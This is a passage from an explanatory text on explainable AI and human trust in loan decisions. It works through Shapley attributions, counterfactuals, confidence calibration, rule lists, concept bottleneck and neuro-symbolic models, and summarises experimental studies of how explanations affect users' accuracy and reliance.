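Many feature attributions use the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. SHAP, one of the two attribution methods that Guo and colleagues tested on hospital data, uses this formula.

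The calculation needs the scores that the model would give if it had only some of the applicant's data. The model cannot run with an input missing, so the program fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the results:

| Data taken from this applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.45 |

The program then adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order:

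- If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.60 (+0.10), and debt then lowers it to 0.45 (−0.15).
- If debt comes first, it lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.30 (−0.20), and income then raises it to 0.45 (+0.15).

Each input's contribution is the average of its two changes, which is +0.125 for income and −0.175 for debt. Their sum, −0.05, is exactly the difference between this applicant's score and the average. The officer would see a bar for income pointing towards approval and a longer bar for debt pointing towards refusal. A model with 11 inputs has nearly 40 million possible orders, so programs use shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

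The bars account for the score, but they do not show whether it is correct. Shapley values add up in this way for any model, however bad. If someone had accidentally swapped the labels "repaid" and "defaulted" in the training data, the model would recommend the wrong people and the bars would still add up. Two applicants with the same income and debt get identical bars, even if one later repays and the other defaults. The officer can learn something about correctness only by comparing the bars with their own knowledge of lending. For example, a bar showing that heavy debt had *raised* the score would be a good reason to distrust the recommendation.

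Long bars can also make a doubtful recommendation look decisive. This applicant's score is close to the threshold because two strong influences nearly cancel out. The officer would have to add up the bars to notice this, whereas the score alone shows it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) considers the possibility that a row of short bars might warn users when a model is unsure, because no input would stand out, but two of this applicant's bars are long.

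Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to judge, from census data, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction and chose which answer to keep. Those who also saw Shapley bars switched to the AI's answer about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, as did people who saw no explanation. But only nine people saw the bars, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

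*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a larger experiment on loan applications, with 288 members of the public assigned to six groups. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four also saw one type of explanation each: Shapley bars, three similar applicants, three counterfactuals or a rule. Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided on eight more without it. Cau and Spano expected Shapley bars to produce the most accurate decisions. The result (p = 0.035) did not meet the threshold of 0.01, which they had set in advance to account for testing several hypotheses.

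In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) later reanalyzed part of this data together with results from 96 people who screened job applicants. They compared attributions with rules and summaries of how the model generally behaves. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with attributions. But deciding correctly in those cases means agreeing with the AI, so attributions may only have been more persuasive.

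When the AI was wrong and unsure, attributions seemed to reduce over-reliance among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking and increase it among people who do. The second group may have used the attribution bars to convince themselves that the AI was right. The finding rests on 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041, which is too little evidence to justify a bank grouping its officers by personality.

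### Finding a change that would reverse the advice

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program tries different inputs to find the smallest change that would alter the recommendation. Suppose the model would give the same applicant a score of 0.50 if she owed £6,000. The explanation would then be that the model would have recommended approval if she had owed £4,000 less. Usually more than one change would work; an income of £34,000, for instance, might have the same effect. DiCE, the program in Cau and Spano's experiment, looks for several counterfactuals that differ from one another.

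The officer could not have worked this out from the Shapley bars. Debt contributed −0.175, but clearing it would not necessarily raise the score by 0.175, because the bar compares the applicant's debt with other applicants' debts, not with zero. Income counted in her favour, yet a higher income would still reverse the refusal. The two explanations are consistent because an attribution compares her with other applicants, while a counterfactual compares her with a slightly different version of herself.

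A counterfactual helps the loan officer decide what to check. If the credit record still lists a £4,000 loan that the applicant has paid off, correcting it would reverse the recommendation, while correcting a £500 mistake would probably make no difference. A counterfactual can also expose a bad reason for the recommendation. If the smallest change that would lead to approval were a different postcode, the officer would have grounds to ignore the advice and report the model.

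Nearly every loan refusal would become an approval at some level of debt or income, whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so a sensible counterfactual is weak evidence that the model's advice is right. The size of the change it describes is also an unreliable guide to how doubtful the recommendation is, because it depends on how the designer compares different kinds of change, such as £4,000 of debt and two more years in a job.

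In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, no type of explanation improved accuracy enough to meet the significance threshold, though counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015). Cau and Spano nevertheless write in their abstract that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy". In an exploratory analysis, counterfactuals had a significantly more positive effect on agreement with the AI when it was right than when it was wrong (p = 0.005), which is what an explanation should do to support calibrated trust. Because this analysis was unplanned and each participant saw only three wrong predictions, the result needs to be confirmed in another experiment before it can justify choosing counterfactuals. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions.

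### Finding similar applicants

An example-based explanation needs a definition of "similar". A common method divides each difference between two applicants by the typical spread of that input, so that pounds of income and years of employment can be compared. Suppose incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £5,000, and the current applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. A past applicant who earned £32,000 and owed £9,000 differs by 0.2 on each input, so the distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. Another who earned £30,000 but owed £14,000 is at a distance of 0.8. The program shows the nearest few past applicants. Cau and Spano's program showed three examples.

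When an explanation shows a loan officer similar applicants, the designer has to choose what to show about them. Cau and Spano displayed the model's prediction for each one. If the model would refuse all of these applicants, the officer learns that it treats similar people alike, which it would probably do whether it was right or wrong. What happened to the applicants is much better evidence of whether the model is right. If 15 of 20 similar borrowers repaid, the officer has a reason to doubt a recommendation to refuse.

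Three examples are too few to show whether an applicant is likely to repay. If 45% of people like the current applicant repay, then about 43% of the time at least two of the three similar borrowers shown will have repaid. An officer who went with the majority would do little better than tossing a coin. Showing more examples reduces the influence of chance, but each additional one is less similar to the applicant.

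The bank's records are also biased because they contain outcomes only for people who received loans. Officers who lent to someone with a low score probably had a good reason, such as a reliable guarantor, so similar borrowers may have repaid more often than the current applicant would. The screen should at least show how many similar applicants the bank refused, so the officer can see how many outcomes are missing.

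In the loan experiment, showing similar applicants had no measurable effect on accuracy, agreement with the AI or mental effort, even though the screens looked almost the same as those for counterfactuals. The experiment was not a fair test of examples with known outcomes. In Guo and colleagues' hospital data, similar patients carried more information than attributions did, which suggests that examples can contain useful evidence that people fail to extract.

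### Showing how confident the model is

A confidence score addresses the officer's question directly. If the model's scores are accurate, 45% of applicants who score 0.45 will repay, so a recommendation to refuse them is right only 55% of the time. An officer who sees that score has good reason to investigate, even if every bar in the attribution chart looks sensible.

Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the model is right. Out of all the recommendations with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Suppose the bank's model gives only two levels of confidence, both calibrated:

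| Confidence | Applications | Right | Wrong | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 25 | 4.75 |
| 65% | 500 | 325 | 175 | 0.46 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | |

The diagnostic value of high confidence is (475 ÷ 800) ÷ (25 ÷ 200) = 4.75, compared with 1.5 for the sensible-looking explanation in the earlier example. If a check still costs £20 and an uncaught error £100, accepting the confident recommendations and checking the others would cost £12,500, compared with £15,200 when officers relied on that explanation.

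Calibration alone does not make confidence scores useful. A model that showed 80% for every application would be perfectly calibrated at this bank, but its officers would learn nothing about which recommendations to doubt. The constant score would also hide the model's weakness with self-employed applicants. The bank therefore needs confidence scores that vary from case to case and are calibrated within each group that matters.

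To check calibration, the bank can sort past recommendations into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share of its recommendations that were right. The average gap, weighted by band size, is the *expected calibration error*. Suppose 88% of the recommendations shown at 95% confidence were right, and 72% of those shown at 65%. Average confidence and overall accuracy would both still be 80%, so a bank that compared only the totals would see no problem. The calibration error would be 7 percentage points, and the recommendations shown at 95% would include 60 errors instead of the 25 officers expected.

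People can use an AI's calibrated confidence to decide when to rely on it. In the main part of an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 72 people each made 40 income predictions. Half of them saw the AI's confidence in a form such as "correct 9 times out of 10". They switched to the AI's answer more often than the other participants when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. Participants who did not see the AI's confidence switched about equally often at every confidence level. The effect was similar when participants delegated decisions to the AI without seeing its prediction.

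This better-directed trust did not make participants' decisions more accurate. On their own, they were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. They usually agreed already with the AI's high-confidence predictions, and the cases where its confidence was low were hard for them too, so their own answers were no improvement. Zhang and colleagues also told some participants the person's marital status, which the AI lacked, but this made no significant difference. The AI was almost as accurate without this fact (83% compared with 84%), so knowing it may not have given people much of an advantage.

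Confidence scores will improve the bank's decisions most where officers have information that the model lacks, such as how a caterer's income varies over the year. Officers can then use a low score as a signal to apply that information.

### When confidence is misleading

People also follow an AI's stated confidence when it is misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right half the time, about twice as often as people in a pilot. Its confidence matched its accuracy in eight puzzles, being high when the answer was right or low when it was wrong, and was reversed in seven.

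Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when confidence was high for right advice and low for wrong advice, but by only 2 points when the reverse was true. Misleading confidence caused both kinds of inappropriate reliance. People gave up more right answers for confident wrong advice, and they ignored right advice that came with low confidence. The study's measure of rejecting right advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29, where a score above 1 means that people kept their wrong answer more often than they corrected it.

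The difference between 20 points and 2 exaggerates what a bank could gain from calibrating its model. Fregosi and colleagues called a single answer "calibrated" if its confidence matched whether it was right, but calibration is a property of a set of answers. A well-calibrated AI is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and this study would have counted each of those errors as miscalibrated. On the "calibrated" puzzles, the AI's confidence therefore came close to revealing whether its answer was right. Participants also all saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

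Participants in the experiment rated confident advice as clearly more useful than unconfident advice (2.48 compared with 1.87 on a four-point scale), but rated advice as only slightly more useful when its confidence was appropriate than when it was not (2.21 compared with 2.09).

Cau and Spano's loan experiment shows the same problem with a real model. The eight predictions in the main session were not a random sample, because the researchers had chosen them to include several errors. Half of the four high-confidence predictions were right, as were three of the four low-confidence ones. High confidence was therefore, if anything, a sign of error. People followed it all the same:

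| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 88% | 79% |
| Low confidence | 57% | 72% |
| All | 69% | 77% |

Participants followed a larger share of the AI's wrong advice than of its right advice (a gap of −7 points, after rounding), and 52% of their decisions were right. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right on five of the eight applications, or 62.5%. With so few applications, these figures depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked. But participants had just practised on eight similar applications with feedback, and this practice did not teach them to discount the AI's confidence.

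The scores were also hard to interpret. The low ones ranged from 9% to 43%, although a model choosing between two options should never be less than 50% sure of the one it picks. They came from a separate measure of uncertainty, not from the probability of being right. An officer who took "9% confident" literally would do the opposite of what the AI recommended. The rules in the experiment could be misread in a similar way. Each came with a "precision" of about 95% or more, which measured how often the rule matched the model's output, but an officer could easily take it as the chance that the advice was right.

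A bank should show confidence only as a tested probability that the recommendation is right, and label it that way, because officers are unlikely to notice wrong figures on their own.

### Adding an explanation to a prediction

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 27 students as they received each piece of information in turn, whereas most experiments compare people who saw an explanation with people who did not. The students solved puzzles by working out the missing panel of a visual pattern. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either a written reason from a language model or a saliency map shown as a heatmap. They could change their answer after each step.

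| | Before AI | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students were more accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, though no more confident. The explanation increased their confidence without improving their accuracy, which suggests that designers who measure success by users' confidence could be misled. The explanation also did not help students catch the AI's errors. On puzzles the AI got wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation. With 27 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit.

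In a second experiment, 100 students solved similar puzzles, each with one kind of support. Those without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with AI were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities to its prediction did not significantly change accuracy. People who saw probabilities corrected the most AI errors (37.5%) and people who saw written explanations corrected the fewest (16.2%), but the differences among the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

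Cohen and colleagues then calculated how often a simple rule based on the probabilities would have been right. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and kept the student's answer otherwise. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. Nobody has tested the rule on new people, but the result suggests that the students did not use all the information in the probabilities.

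Explanations worked much better in a third experiment, in which 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | AI errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
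| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations followed more of the AI's correct advice and corrected more of its errors, so they were not simply more willing to agree. They were the only group more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. Each group also had only 20 people. Still, the advantage in accuracy is large, and it contrasts with the lack of benefit in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the source of the expert explanations in the table.

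One plausible reason for the difference between the puzzles and the LSAT is that readers can check a written argument directly against a written question, but have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. The AI's probabilities were also less helpful on the LSAT questions, where it often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers. Because the experiments also used different models, they cannot show which difference mattered. For a loan officer, the closest equivalent to a checkable argument would be a reason that refers to a particular line in the applicant's documents, which a bar chart of inputs does not provide.

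### What the experiments show together

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a *meta-analysis*, which statistically combines the results of many experiments. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies compared separate groups of people on tasks with right and wrong answers, and the explanations were attributions, examples or counterfactuals.

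Haag measured the differences between groups with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference in average accuracy by how much accuracy varies from person to person. If officers' accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 would mean an improvement of 5 points.

| Comparison | Participants | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
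| AI advice with explanations, compared with AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The 0.52 figure is a moderate improvement, but it combines the effect of the advice with that of the explanation. A company that sells explanations could therefore mislead customers by quoting it, even though the figure is accurate. The second comparison measures only the effect of adding explanations. At the bank, a *g* of 0.09 would raise accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points, or nine more correct decisions per thousand.

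Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's *risk of bias*, which depends on factors such as whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and reported all the results they had planned to. Explanations had an effect of 0.05 in low-risk studies (not statistically significant, p = 0.38), 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

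The type of explanation made no significant difference:

| Explanation, compared with AI advice alone | *g* | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | below 0.01 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | 0.83 |

The differences among the three explanation types in this table could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), and the estimates for examples and counterfactuals are much less precise than the one for attributions. The table therefore does not show that only attributions work. Haag argues that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task, which would also explain why the LSAT results differ so much from those for visual puzzles.

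The average effect is near zero, but results varied moderately from study to study, so some designs may help a good deal and others may do harm. Most of the variation came from five unusual comparisons. The analysis leaves out tasks in which people estimate a quantity and experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations.

Most importantly, Haag measured accuracy, not trust. A small gain in accuracy may only mean that people followed more advice, as in the earlier example of 200 loan applications. An explanation could also improve people's judgement without making their decisions more accurate, as confidence scores did for Zhang and colleagues' participants.

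Some of the groups that Haag counted as receiving AI advice alone also saw a confidence score. The bank should use advice with a calibrated confidence score as the standard baseline in its own trials, because confidence is easy to show, quick to read and directly relevant to whether the advice is right. An attribution or a counterfactual should have to improve on that baseline. One that doesn't may still belong in an auditor's report or in a letter to a refused applicant.

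## Building neuro-symbolic and rule-based systems that show their reasoning

Attributions, counterfactuals and comparisons with similar cases all leave the loan officer with a model that nobody can follow. The bank could instead choose a model whose steps a person can follow, so that the calculation itself is the explanation. This can be a short list of rules if the data is a table of incomes and debts, or a neuro-symbolic system if a neural network first has to read payslips and bank statements.

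### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations that make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. Her main reason is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, the organisation could use the explanation in place of the model. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones those are.

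An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks this conclusion did not follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two factors can appear to use race.

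COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. According to Rudin, three rules about age and past crimes predict arrests as well as COMPAS does. A judge who read those rules would see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge, and could allow for it. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

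Rudin disputes the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs such as income and debt. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, and the team gained far more by reading the results and repairing the data. Neural networks do have an advantage on images, sound and text. A bank can find out whether a readable model is less accurate for its own loans by testing it against an opaque one on the same past applications.

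Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that readable models may just as well enable distrust as trust, because they "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". For example, an officer who finds that one rule treats all irregular income as a danger sign may rightly stop relying on the model for farmers. But this argument concerns the information a readable model offers, and only experiments can show whether people use it.

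### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the computer reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. The bank's list might look like this, with each rule's record on 1,000 past applications beside it:

| Rule | Applications | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If repayments would take more than 45% of income, refuse | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| 2. Otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse | 150 | 90 | 60% |
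| 3. Otherwise, approve | 650 | 540 | 83% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

A program can learn such a list from data by searching for the one with the lowest sum of error rate and length penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 per rule, an extra rule stays only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point, or 10 applications in 1,000. A higher penalty gives a shorter list that may make more mistakes. CORELS, the program that produced Rudin's three rules, guarantees that no other list would have a lower sum on the training data.

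The officer can read a complete and faithful reason directly from the list. For example, an applicant whose repayments would come to 48% of her income and who missed a payment last year is refused under rule 1. Borrowing less would get her past rule 1, but she would then be refused under rule 2, which an attribution chart would not make clear.

The rules alone do not show how far to trust a recommendation, so the officer also needs a record of how often each rule has been right. All three rules sound sensible, and an officer might find rule 2 the most convincing, although it is right only 60% of the time. At the earlier costs of £20 for a check and £100 for an uncaught error, the officer should accept recommendations from rules 1 and 3 and check those from rule 2. That costs £17,000, compared with £20,000 for checking either every recommendation or none. It is still more than the £12,500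 for the calibrated confidence score in the earlier example, because three rules sort applications only coarsely. For example, an applicant at 46% of income gets the same treatment as one at 90%.

### Concept bottleneck models

Rules need inputs such as "missed a payment", but a bank statement is a page of figures. A *concept bottleneck model* addresses this in two stages. A neural network first estimates which of a fixed set of human-readable concepts are present in the raw input. A simple formula then calculates a prediction from those concepts alone.

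Suppose the bank's formula starts at −1.5, adds 2 for regular income, adds 1 for savings and subtracts 2 for a missed payment. It recommends approval if the total is above zero. For the self-employed caterer who wants £8,000, the network detects savings but not regular income or a missed payment. Her total is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the formula recommends refusal. The standard logistic curve converts this total into a 38% chance of repaying.

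The officer can see both stages and correct the first. If the statements show that the caterer earns most of her money every summer, the officer can mark her income as regular. This raises the total to 1.5 and the chance of repaying to 82%, and changes the recommendation to approval. With an attribution, the officer could only have disagreed with the recommendation as a whole.

Designers must decide how many concepts to show. Rudin cites the familiar estimate that people can handle about seven things at once. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) showed six concepts on the screen in the experiments they report in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Fewer concepts are easier to read but leave out more of what matters in the raw input.

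### Neural networks combined with logic

Neuro-symbolic systems allow richer reasoning than a weighted sum. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines neural networks with a programming language whose facts and rules can have probabilities. Its standard demonstration is adding two handwritten digits. A neural network estimates the probability that each image shows each possible digit, and an ordinary rule of arithmetic adds the digits.

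Let the network read one image as 3 (probability 0.9) or 8 (0.1), and the other as 5 (0.8) or 6 (0.2). Assuming that the two readings are independent, the program multiplies their probabilities:

| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

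The answer is 8, with probability 0.72. If several pairs of digits gave the same sum, the program would add their probabilities. A user who doubts the answer only needs to check the two images, because the addition is always right. If the second digit is plainly a 6, the user can set it to 6, and the answer becomes 9 with probability 0.9. A bank could use the same design to read a payslip, where mistaking a 3 for an 8 would turn £3,000 a month into £8,000.

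The system can also learn from the sums alone, so nobody has to label the digits. If the true sum is 9, only the pair 3 and 6 fits, so training makes the network more likely to read the first image as 3 and the second as 6.

Small uncertainties compound over a long chain of reasoning. If a decision depends on ten independent readings and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 82%. A screen that showed ten separate readings at 98% would therefore reassure users more than it should. The final figure is also reliable only if the network's probabilities are, so the bank has to check the calibration of both.

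Logic Tensor Networks instead handle uncertainty by giving every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network to make a set of logical rules as true as possible (Gibaut, Grassiotto and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic AI and Its Taxonomy*, 2023). One common formula sets the truth of "if A, then B" at 1 − A + A × B. For example, one rule might be "if an applicant missed a payment, the loan is risky". If the network rates "missed a payment" at 0.9 and "risky" at 0.4, the rule's truth is 1 − 0.9 + 0.36 = 0.46. Raising "risky" to 0.8 increases the rule's truth to 0.82, so training pushes the network in that direction.

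Two features of this design affect trust. First, a degree of truth is not a probability. Another common formula would rate the same rule at 0.5 instead of 0.46, so the bank should not show officers such a number as the chance of being right. Second, when the rules only shape the training, the finished network can still break them in a particular case, whereas DeepProbLog applies its rule every time it gives an answer. A rule displayed beside a Logic Tensor Network's output may therefore describe what training encouraged rather than how the network reached this decision.

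Gibaut and colleagues describe another design, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures of simple objects. One network finds the objects, a second component translates a question such as "Is there a sphere next to the cube?" into a program, and a third runs the program. A user can therefore check separately whether the system found the right objects and whether it understood the question.

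### Correcting a system through its explanations

Changing one concept repairs only one decision, but a readable explanation can help developers repair the fault behind it. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a test for this with computer-generated pictures of blocks. One class contained scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, but the large cube was grey in all the training pictures. A system could therefore score well by detecting grey, but would fail when the cube was another colour.

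An ordinary image network did just that. Heatmaps showed which objects it attended to, but not whether their colour or their shape mattered. The neuro-symbolic system first turned each picture into a table of objects with their shapes, sizes, colours and materials, and its explanation marked the entries that had influenced the decision. A correction could then say that colour was irrelevant. The developers retrained the system with a penalty for relying on anything that the corrections ruled out:

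| | Pictures like those in training | Pictures without the misleading pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network, after correcting its heatmaps | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Neuro-symbolic system | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Neuro-symbolic system, after correcting its explanations | 100% | 91.3% |

The left-hand column would have justified nearly complete trust in any of the four. The neuro-symbolic system had also learned the misleading pattern despite its readable design, but that design made the fault visible and gave the developers a way to reduce it. A single general correction, that grey is never relevant, raised accuracy on the cube-and-cylinder class from 53% to 84%, although accuracy across all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%.

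Stammer and colleagues used no human participants. They simulated the user by feeding in the true class definitions, so the experiment shows what perfect corrections can achieve, not whether people would think of them. The part of the system that made the decision was itself a neural network, and the explanation was a feature attribution computed over the table of objects. This is easier to read than a heatmap, but like other post-hoc explanations, it may not accurately reflect how the network reached its decision.

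### How a readable rule can mislead

A system can apply a correct rule and reach the right answer while assigning the wrong meanings to the terms in the rule. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) call this a *reasoning shortcut* in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They imagine a self-driving car with the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". Suppose its network confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, because either one triggers the rule, so training on the car's actions doesn't reveal the mistake. But if the same network controls an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will treat pedestrians as red lights and drive on.

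The same thing can happen with digits. Suppose the training data contain only two kinds of pair, 2 with 3 (labelled 5) and 2 with 4 (labelled 6). A network that reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 gets every training sum right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Given a 3 and a 4, it computes 2 + 3 and outputs 5 instead of 7.

At the bank, the rule might refuse anyone with a missed payment or an unauthorised overdraft, and the network might mix up the two. The system's recommendations would be just as accurate, so an auditor checking accuracy would not notice the error. But an applicant refused for an overdraft would receive a letter about a missed payment that never happened. If the bank later decided to tolerate overdrafts, it would start lending to people who had missed payments.

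An officer who compares the stated concept with the documents can notice that they don't match, even though the recommendation is good. The mismatch is a poor reason to reject the recommendation for that application, but it is well worth reporting to the developers, because there is now less reason to trust the model under new rules than on the present task.

Developers can reduce the risk in several ways:

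- They can label some concepts directly. In the digit example, labelling the 2s is enough if the network reads all images of a digit alike, because 3 and 4 then follow from the sums.
- They can add tasks that use the same concepts. One new kind of pair, 2 with 2 labelled 4, would expose the faulty reading, which gives 6.
- They can make the system report its doubt. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, combine several networks that fit the training answers equally well but are encouraged to read the concepts differently. If half of them see a pedestrian and half a red light, the system can be sure that the car should stop and unsure why.

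Each of these remedies has limits. Labels cost money and can be wrong. Bogani and colleagues used a well-known collection of bird photographs in which the labels describe the species rather than the individual picture, so a bird seen from behind can be labelled "striped breast". They therefore had to check by hand the pictures they showed to people. Extra tasks may rule out one shortcut but leave another. Reporting doubt alerts the user to an ambiguous concept but does not resolve the ambiguity.

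Concepts can also carry information their names don't suggest, a problem known as *leakage*. A network usually gives each concept a number between 0 and 1, and the screen shows "detected" above 0.5. Suppose the network gives "missed a payment" a value of 0.6 in one postcode and 0.9 in another. The officer sees "detected" for both applicants, but the formula treats them differently because of where they live. Leakage is most likely when developers train both stages together, because training then adjusts the numbers to carry any information that improves the final prediction.

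Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the formula uses it leaves little room for hidden information, and so does training the two stages separately. Both methods reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the leaked information may have been improving the predictions. If rounding reduces accuracy, the displayed concepts did not fully explain the system's decisions.

### Whether people catch errors in readable models

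The best-known experiments on readable models complicate Rudin's argument. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had a total of 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its full workings or only its predictions. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output. However, they did not follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspect that the extra figures distracted them from the apartment itself.

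Bogani and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models with 705 people in two studies. One group of participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other sorted photographs of two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "white throat". Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Nobody learned the right answers along the way. Average accuracy was:

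| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| AI's answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| AI's answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The overall differences among the three kinds of AI support could be due to chance. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw its concepts were right about 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer (p = 0.047). The averages imply that both groups followed the model about 87% of the time when it was right. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice was therefore roughly 55 points for those who saw the concepts and 43 for those who saw only the answer.

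The bird study did not replicate this result. Its averages imply a gap of about 40 points both with the answer alone and with fixed concepts, and about 49 points when people could change the concepts. Each participant saw only two wrong answers, and the email result only just reached significance, so it needs confirmation before anyone relies on it. But it does show that the loss of vigilance among Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants is not inevitable. A concept that readers can check against the email may take less effort to use than a table of weights.

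People left most of the wrongly detected concepts uncorrected. They changed 22% of them for emails and 33% for birds, compared with 9% and 5% of the correctly detected ones, so their changes went mostly in the right direction. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

With birds, people who used the feature were right 86% of the time, significantly more than those who saw only the AI's answer. This comparison leaves out everyone who ignored the feature, so the remaining people may have done better because they were more careful. Bogani and colleagues point out that leaving out the same kind of people made no difference with emails. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since being careful may help more on an unfamiliar task.

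Stated trust, measured on an eight-question scale, did not differ significantly among the AI groups in either study. On one question, people who had changed concepts agreed less that the system could do better than a human novice. Correcting the system gave them a fair reason to think less of it, but the scale does not measure whether their lower rating was more accurate.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. The model was right about seven of the ten and displayed concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", which the experts could adjust with sliders. The experts adjusted concepts in 32 of the 120 diagnoses. They agreed with the model's first answer in 66% of those cases and 82% of the others.

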